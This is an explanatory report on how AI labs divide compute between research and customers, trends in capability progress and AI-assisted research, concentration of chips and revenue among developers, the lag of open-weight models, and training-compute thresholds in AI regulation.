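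The half-year totals could also come from a lab that puts customers first. Suppose a lab has 100 chips, and its customers need 50 of them for eight busy hours a day and 20 for the other sixteen. Serving then uses an average of 30 chips and research gets 70, even if the lab always serves customers first. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, which suggests that it gives customers priority. The caps suggest that it didn't put every customer ahead of research, but some of the chips running research at peak times may have been in use for large training runs that were expensive to interrupt.

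Outsiders would need hourly records of what each group of chips was doing while the caps were in force and how many requests the lab turned away. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose could include this information, but totals published every two weeks would hide what happened during the busy hours.

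## Trends and forecasts: the pace of progress

Reasoning and reinforcement learning (RL) clearly improve individual models, and they may also have sped up progress across the whole field. The best available model has improved faster since about 2024 on the two measures researchers cite most. It is harder to say how much of this acceleration is due to reasoning and how long it can last.

### Two measures of progress

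The Epoch Capabilities Index combines its benchmarks by item response theory, a method from educational testing, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. Each model has an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the parameter s sets how steeply the score changes around that point. Models that were never tested on the same benchmarks can still be placed on one scale if enough benchmarks overlap. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 by definition, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A point has no fixed practical meaning, so any claim that progress doubled holds only on this scale.

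Epoch AI estimates that the best score among AI models rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast. The estimate is based on the 17 models that set a new record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, testing 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet and choosing the one with the smallest error. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave 90% ranges of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve, so progress may have sped up gradually.

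METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can handle. People do the same tasks first, and the time they take is the task's length. A model's horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore solves about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though it may need only minutes. These are some of the results:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
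|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 6 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes |

Horizons grow exponentially, so researchers study their logarithm. Epoch AI found that progress on that scale became 40% faster in October 2024. The recent figures are imprecise because few of the tasks were long enough to test the best models. The estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 ranges from under two hours to over 20.

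### What happened in 2026

Epoch AI updated the index in September 2026 with a simpler comparison. It fitted one line to the record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini onwards. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. Claude Fable 5 set the latest record in June with 162.5, half a point above the reasoning line. No model released by mid-August beat it, but two-month gaps between records are normal. Extended to early December, the reasoning line reaches about 169, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175.

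Time horizons have kept growing too. Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. At that rate, a model released a year after Claude Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of about 34 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued for some capabilities, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

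Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up again. After eleven weeks at the company, METR staff estimated that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the rate rose from about 15 to about 29 points a year, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The acceleration is probably real, but its size is much less certain than the 1.9 figure suggests.

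### Did reasoning cause the acceleration?

The April 2024 breakpoint comes five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Even the late end of its range, 19 August, is too early.

The method explains part of this. Epoch AI required its two trend lines to meet, but reasoning models brought a sudden jump in scores as well as a steeper trend. Lines that must meet can fit a jump only by bending before it happens. The September update, which doesn't require the lines to meet, shows how large this effect can be. Its two lines are 4.7 points apart on the day o1-preview came out, and if extended backwards, they cross in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model.

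Even so, some of the acceleration probably did come first. Among models without reasoning, the record rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It rose by 6.7 points in the next six and a half months, up to Anthropic's release of an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the slow start may partly reflect measurement error, but reasoning can't explain the rise that followed.

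More compute might explain the acceleration in AI progress. Returns to compute are logarithmic, so steady growth, such as OpenAI's roughly fourfold increases in 2024 and again in 2025, produces steady gains and no acceleration. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023. The models of 2024 were the first that labs could train on most of those chips, so a burst of new hardware arrived at about the time progress sped up.

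Measured progress also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's horizons and a mathematics index. All three lean towards mathematics and programming, where RL works best because a computer can check the answers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measures would be. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. However, a change would have been hard to detect, because models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use tools, and there was only about a year of earlier data.

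Epoch AI also warns that longer reasoning, heavier use of RL and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of one another. Researchers can't separate their effects by timing alone, but three other comparisons could help.

In July 2025 Alibaba had two versions of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, one that reasons and one that answers directly. The reasoning version scored 144.8 on the index and the other scored 139.0. This 5.8-point difference is close to the 4.7-point jump between the trend lines, but it reflects both reasoning and the training for it, because the two versions' post-training also differed.

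Another test would be to score each year's best model using the same amount of inference compute per task. If the top score still rose by 14 points a year, better training would explain most of the acceleration, but if it rose by only 6, longer reasoning would explain most of it.

Labs also adopted the new methods at different times, which provides a rough natural experiment. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026), argues that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI, which then led the field for a while, so its trend became the frontier's trend. The slope of Anthropic's own trend doubled only in late 2025. On this account, no lab has sped up twice, and Anthropic's recent acceleration is the same one OpenAI went through a year earlier.

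Epoch AI's scores broadly support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and by about 22 points a year from then to Fable 5. The second figure is somewhat exaggerated because the period ends on a record score. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, before the faster growth began. That model scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor, and the next one, three months later, added only 1.2. Reasoning therefore seems to have produced a single jump, and the later acceleration needs another cause. Possible causes include much larger RL runs and AI-assisted research. Knowing how much RL Anthropic did each year would help decide between them, but the company hasn't published this.

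### A gain that labs can make only once

Some of the acceleration may be impossible to repeat, however much of it came from RL and longer reasoning. *METR Time Horizons* argues this from doubling times. If horizons double every 3.5 months for two years, they become about 116 times as long. Research by Whitfill and colleagues, which the essay cites, found that both horizons and compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, or about 12-fold in two years. The faster growth would therefore make horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have, putting models about two years ahead of it.

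The labs got this without increasing their total compute any faster than before, because RL started from a small base. Suppose a lab has 100 units of training compute and uses 1 for RL. Its total grows fourfold a year, and it increases RL thirtyfold a year:

| Year | Total training compute | RL compute | RL's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 400 | 30 | 8% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 900 | 56% |

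A third year of thirtyfold growth in RL compute would require 27,000 units, but the total available would be only 6,400. From then on, RL compute can grow little faster than the total, which grows about fourfold a year. If returns are logarithmic, the yearly gain from more RL would then be about 60% smaller than it was under thirtyfold growth. The same limit applies to inference. A lab can make answers 30 times as long once, but to do it again for the same number of questions, it needs 30 times the serving capacity or tokens that take much less compute to generate.

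After a one-off gain, scores stay at the higher level but go back to rising at roughly the old rate. *METR Time Horizons* forecast such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, though only as a best guess. It had not appeared by late 2026. The public index was still rising at the faster rate in June, and in November an unreleased model scored 16 points higher than Fable 5 on Anthropic's own version. That version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

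The usual reply is that the quantity to look at is effective compute, which counts improvements in methods as well as raw compute. A lab that halves the compute needed for a given result has in effect doubled its compute. If a lab's raw compute grows fourfold in a year and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 12-fold. Effective compute still grows 12-fold if growth in raw compute falls to threefold but methods become four times as efficient.

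Effective compute could keep rising as labs add computing power and inference gets cheaper. Chips deliver about 30% more computing per dollar each year, but the labs' fourfold growth, which analysts measure in H100-equivalents, already includes that gain. Cheaper inference adds to this growth because the same RL budget now buys more attempts.

AI-run research could matter most to the pace of progress. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task is a small example of how AI could speed up progress, since a faster script saves compute on every later run. But it is well defined and easy to check, unlike choosing what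 to research.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

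However, training compute is only part of research compute, and Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half once growth in the rest is included. By the formula given earlier, if research labour and research compute grow in the same proportion, labour accounts for only 55% of the combined gain, so an 80% share for AI becomes 44%. This weakens the reply to the one-off argument, because AI-run research would then still depend on a supply of new chips.

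### When the leading labs run out of other people's chips

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and Anthropic's probably faster, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. At those rates, the two companies' combined share would rise to about 80% within five years, so their growth must eventually slow to that of the chip supply.

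To keep growing fourfold a year after that, they would need the world's supply of AI compute to grow just as fast. In 2025, the largest technology companies spent 70% more, and the world's AI compute tripled. If that relationship holds, fourfold growth requires spending to rise about 2.3-fold a year. Starting from Epoch AI's figure of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, three years of such growth would bring annual spending to nearly $12 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of current world output. The companies that pay for most data centres already spend most of their operating profit on them. Epoch AI concludes that growth on this scale is feasible only if AI begins to speed up the whole economy.

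Progress would probably slow less than this suggests. If growth in compute explained all of the 14 points gained each year on the Capabilities Index, and returns were logarithmic, a fall from fourfold to threefold growth would reduce the gain to about 11 points a year.

The slowdown would be larger if spending stopped rising altogether. With flat spending and chips that improve by 30% a year, a fleet that has just tripled from 33 units to 100 would gain 87 units in the next year and 113 in the year after, or growth of 87% and then 60%. On the same assumption, the index would rise by about 6 points in the first year and 5 in the second, close to the rate before reasoning models. This is why Epoch AI expects no "wall" even if the labs' growth slows.

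A slowdown in compute growth would make it more important how each lab divides its compute. While a lab's total compute grows fourfold a year, research can get twice as much even if its share halves, but with 60% growth, the same cut in share would leave research with less than the year before. Research and serving would then compete much more directly than in 2025, when OpenAI could shift a larger share of its compute to serving and still double the amount used for research.

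### Two views of 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the acceleration to continue. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 10 November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slow down. The group defines this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

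Their main reason is METR's estimate for Anthropic. If AI causes 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Among the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extending lab employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028.

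These forecasts have moved a lot in a year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, one forecaster had moved the date from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This latest change relies heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company.

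In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, because changing how work is done takes longer than improving a model. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. METR's November results fit this view, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

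The two views are partly compatible, since an AI could replace researchers inside a lab in 2027 while hospitals and law firms took another decade to reorganise around it. They conflict over whether good performance on checkable tasks will extend to choosing research directions, and over how soon AI could do all white-collar work in practice.

The AI Futures model assigns each milestone a level of effective compute and predicts when the labs will reach it (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Slower growth in chips delays a milestone, and faster progress in methods brings it forward. A milestone forecast for 2027 requires current trends to continue for only another year or so, which is before Epoch AI expects the leading labs to run out of room to grow. If the milestone needs much more effective compute than expected, the limit on chips could delay it for a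 long time.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on how fast compute grows, because they expect organisations to adapt slowly even to very capable models. But slow adoption would affect compute, since labs increasingly pay for chips with revenue from customers. Slow adoption has not held the labs back so far. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If adoption slowed in 2027, the forecasts for that year would barely change, because companies order chips a year or two ahead. The slowdown would mainly reduce the number of chips labs could afford for 2028 and 2029, both for research and for serving customers.

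## Market data: concentration among developers

OpenAI and Anthropic use a growing share of the world's AI chips, which could eventually leave only two or three companies at the frontier. But so far, some developers with far fewer chips have stayed within a few months of them in model quality.

### Who had the chips at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute had about 6.1 million H100e between them in December 2025:

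| Lab | Median estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own figures for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | A share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Power estimates, cloud bills, known sites |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | A share of Meta's chips, plus rentals |
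| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | The Colossus data centres |

Labs rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates the size of each lab's fleet from electricity, spending and known data centres. It gives each uncertain quantity, such as the mix of chips, a range of plausible values, then calculates the fleet's size many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Epoch AI acknowledges in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that the inputs involve some guesswork.

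The evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity is inconsistent. An internal OpenAI memo put it at 1.4 GW, around 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending rose towards the end of the year, in which case the annual bill is a poor guide to its capacity in December. For Google DeepMind, the main uncertainty is how Google divides its chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and reports that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendations, though some of the cloud half runs DeepMind's models for business customers.

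Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five labs used 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the labs' share was 51%. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute therefore seems sound.

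These estimates stop at December 2025, but later figures suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic have since gained share. Outside forecasts put each company at 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. OpenAI's fleet provided 0.64 million H100e per gigawatt in 2024 and 0.92 million in 2025. If newer chips raise that to 1.25 million, the two companies would together have almost 14 million H100e at 5.5 GW each. If the world stock also triples to 48 million, their combined share would be 29%, up from 18% a year earlier.

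Anthropic has probably also closed much of its gap with OpenAI. Its compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was about four fifths of the quarterly average implied by OpenAI's plan to spend $50 billion that year, though Anthropic paid a premium for some of its chips. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, but it also planned to expand its second Colossus site to around 1.4 million H100e. Google's position is harder to judge because outside customers such as Anthropic use some of its TPUs. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of these chips in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI, more than the median estimate for any lab's entire fleet in the table.

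### How quickly two companies could dominate the supply

Epoch AI's projection that OpenAI and Anthropic could use about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years starts them at 20%. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, theirs grows a third faster:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The two companies' share reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. It would pass 100% after about 5.6 years, so at least one of the assumptions must stop holding before then.

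The result is very sensitive to those assumptions:

| Yearly growth in compute | Share after 2.5 years | Share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies 4-fold, world 3-fold | 41% | 84% |
| Two companies 4-fold, all other users 3-fold | 34% | 51% |
| Two companies 3.3-fold, world 3-fold | 26% | 34% |

The original projection assumes that world supply triples every year regardless of how much the two companies buy. Everyone else's compute would then grow by a factor of 2.75 in the first year but only 1.28 in the fifth, so expansion at Google, Meta and the rest of the industry would have to slow sharply. If other users' compute instead keeps tripling every year, the two companies would have only about half of the total after five years.

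The last row uses OpenAI's forecast that its capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, OpenAI's power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and its compute will grow about 3.3-fold a year, allowing for better chips. If Anthropic grows at the same rate, the two companies' share still rises, but far more slowly.

Chip owners could also limit OpenAI's and Anthropic's share. The two labs rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Google competes with them directly. These companies could keep more chips for their own models or raise rental prices. By May 2026, the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI considers the two labs' demand the most likely cause.

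### How revenue pays for compute

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a "compute feedback loop" in which a better model earns more revenue, which pays for more compute, which helps produce the next model. Inference scaling can strengthen this loop, because businesses that pay by the token spend more when models reason for longer, and the lab can put some of that money into research that a smaller company couldn't afford.

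OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. According to an estimate cited by You and Bye, the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year, so the two companies earned roughly half of it. Their share of the market's revenue was much larger than their share of the world's AI compute.

Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose by nearly 50%, to $10 billion, an increase that The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) links to new models, lower prices and agents. The two companies' combined revenue still grew by about 48% in the quarter, which would be 4.7-fold over a year if sustained. Comparing the two companies is less reliable because,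 according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales.

The slowdown therefore wasn't large enough to stop the labs from buying more chips, but later figures are weaker. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue hadn't risen in two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Two months is a short time, but a lab can't easily cut its chip orders if growth stays that low.

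A lab without large AI sales can keep competing if its investors or parent company are willing to pay for chips. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网, which is more than its revenue, so investors still pay for much of its growth. Google and Meta can buy chips with their advertising profits.

Anthropic's contracts also show how much the company depends on further growth. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, half of it before the end of 2030. It owes $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could pay for a while without growing. But the feedback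 loop would reverse if Anthropic lost many customers.

### How smaller developers keep up

A company that follows the leaders can avoid much of their spending. It can skip many of their experiments by reading published papers, and it can train its model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. It also doesn't need its own data centres, because it can rent chips by the hour or publish its model's weights and let cloud companies serve the model.

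Open-weight models are a good test of how well this works, since many of the strongest come from companies with much smaller budgets. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each major open-weight model on an Artificial Analysis index and looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach it. The time between the two releases is the lag:

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
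|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon's Ergo | 175 days |

By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek's R1 had matched o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, 130 days after o1-preview's release. The best open-weight models have stayed about as far behind since then, which is evidence against the idea that inference scaling shuts out smaller developers.

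The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so the figures at release are lower than the average over time. On its own capabilities index, Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points.

Public benchmarks may also make the gap look too small, because developers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

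In October 2026, shortly before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) before releasing the weights. Part of any future gap in cybersecurity may therefore be intentional.

Distillation explains some of the catching up, but nobody knows how much. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against it in the months before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released. Chinese labs released few major models in that period, and some observers concluded that they couldn't make progress without copying. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, presents K3.1 Pro as a counterexample. The model scored within three points of the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, while the previous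 best open model had been 12 points behind.

K3.1 Pro is a useful but inconclusive counterexample, because Moonshot appears to have built it on the older K3 and outsiders can't tell how well the defences worked. According to Maier, Moonshot attributes the model's gains to using substantially more compute for reinforcement learning (RL), across hundreds of kinds of task. If so, the company came closer to the frontier mainly by doing more inference during training, without a completely new pre-training run.

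Leading labs may still gain an advantage from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could use feedback from users directly in RL. Greater use of their models would then improve training as well as pay for it. The essay also predicts that businesses will use open models mostly for repetitive work. An earlier Interconnects review argued that open models remain in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

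Prices and revenue support that view. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Yet China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Language, regulation and trust in Chinese companies probably explain part of that difference, but many customers also seem willing to pay a large premium for models that are a few months ahead.

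### How far China's chip shortage holds its labs back

Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier with far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips (H100e), 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's second Colossus site. It cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e. A typical AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt, or about $41,000 per H100e at the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet.

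Even so, a site of this size could train a strong model. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, or about 112 million chip-hours on H100s. Horinger could provide that much computing in 58 days if its chips ran as efficiently as H100s, but they probably wouldn't. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Even at half the efficiency, the run would take about four months.

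The shortage is a greater problem for experiments and for serving customers. Publishing a model's weights partly solves the serving problem because foreign cloud companies can then run the model, but the developer earns less from its use and has less money for the next one.

China's domestic supply will remain small for several years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory for its chips as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying these figures gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total output of computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Long agent sessions depend more on memory than on arithmetic speed, so Huawei should catch up faster in inference capacity than in training capacity.

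Imports could change this much sooner. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so three million would provide slightly more compute than OpenAI and Anthropic had combined at the end of 2025.

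### Ord's predictions about copies, access and competition

Ord argued in a February 2025 essay for Forethought that inference scaling would change who benefits from AI. He considered a scenario in which pre-training stays near the level of GPT-4 while labs use much more inference to answer each request. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), an October version for the Centre for the Governance of AI, starts from GPT-5 instead and makes several claims more cautiously.

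The change in Ord's view is clearest for open-weight models. In February he wrote that inference scaling would reduce their benefits and risks, because anyone who downloads the weights still has to pay for a lot of inference. In October he wrote that it would "somewhat" reduce them, and added an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding out how to obtain a biological weapon, because they can afford a great deal of inference on each task.

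Events since then fit the October version better. Few people can run the best open-weight models themselves. If K3.1 Pro has the 2.8 trillion parameters of its predecessor and stores them as compactly as Kimi K2.6 does, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than two servers with eight H100s each can hold in memory. But cloud companies can rent out access to the model, so its weights are still valuable to users without the hardware. Ord's exception also looks justified. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned newly published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

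Ord also predicted that labs could run fewer copies of a new model at launch. When a lab finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies at once, which Amodei had put in the millions. If inference scaling makes each task take 100 times more compute, those chips can do only 1% as many tasks as they could with an equally capable model without the extra inference. In October, Ord added that one could also think of this as the same number of copies working 100 times more slowly.

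The trade-off is real, and the shortages of 2026 are consistent with it. Axios reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. But Ord's calculation holds the number of chips fixed, whereas OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025, which alone offsets much of a 100-fold increase in inference per task.

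The labs can therefore still run a very large number of copies of a model. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and probably around 1% of its compute to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, so all of its compute might have been enough for a million such agents. In *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models. A lab with 15% of that memory could run 5 million to 26 million. Inference scaling may delay the wide use of a new model, but it no longer seems likely to keep the number of copies small for long.

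Ord expected users with more money to get better answers. In February he contrasted this with Coca-Cola, which is the same for rich and poor, and noted that OpenAI charged ten times as much for the version of its model that used the most inference. The fourfold difference in cost between low and maximum effort on GPT-6 Astra fits his prediction. But the advantage of paying more can disappear quickly, as it did when GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched Astra for 22% of the cost.

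The inequality between the labs and everyone else is larger. A lab's own researchers can use its newest model before customers can. Many companies and governments could afford the Navier–Stokes run, which cost about $6.5 million at list prices, but they couldn't have used OpenAI's unreleased model, and few could have obtained capacity for 10,000 agents on the day they wanted it.

Ord also suggested that inference scaling might leave more room for smaller companies. Developing a model is a fixed cost, which a company with more customers can spread over more tasks, but every company pays for inference on each task. Suppose development costs $1 billion and inference costs 10 cents per task. A company with a billion tasks then pays an average of $1.10 per task, while a rival with 100 million tasks pays $10.10. If inference rises to $10 per task, the averages become $11 and $20, so the smaller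 company pays less than twice as much per task as the larger one, instead of about nine times as much.

The argument works only if development costs stay fixed. If development also becomes ten times as expensive, the two companies pay $20 and $110 per task, and the disadvantage is again more than fivefold. Anthropic's accounts look more like the second case, since its spending on research compute has risen along with its sales. Large companies can also run inference more cheaply, because they have enough requests to fill large batches and enough money to design their own chips or sign long contracts.

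## Policy studies: rules that depend on how compute is used

Laws on advanced AI mostly use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. Critics object that this ignores inference, which can make a model much more capable after training. Newer proposals would instead regulate how labs divide their chips between research and customers.

### What a training-compute threshold counts

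The best-known threshold is in Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. At the prices used earlier for Anthropic's runs, that much training costs about $22 million, which many companies could afford.

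Recital 111 of the Act counts all the compute used to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but not the compute later used to serve customers. Reinforcement learning (RL), including its rollouts, fits this description, and Ord also reads the Act this way. A model that uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^24 for RL therefore crosses the threshold, although neither stage would cross it alone.

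California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and explicitly counts compute used for reinforcement learning (RL). Some of its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. An executive order by President Biden set the same threshold for reporting, but President Trump revoked it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European, American and British approaches and finds that none attaches duties to inference.

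### How inference gets around a threshold

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. A training threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would cover the larger model but not the smaller one. In this example, each tenfold increase in inference substitutes for about a 5.6-fold increase in training compute. That is realistic for some techniques, but Ord acknowledges that they often stop helping before inference has increased that much.

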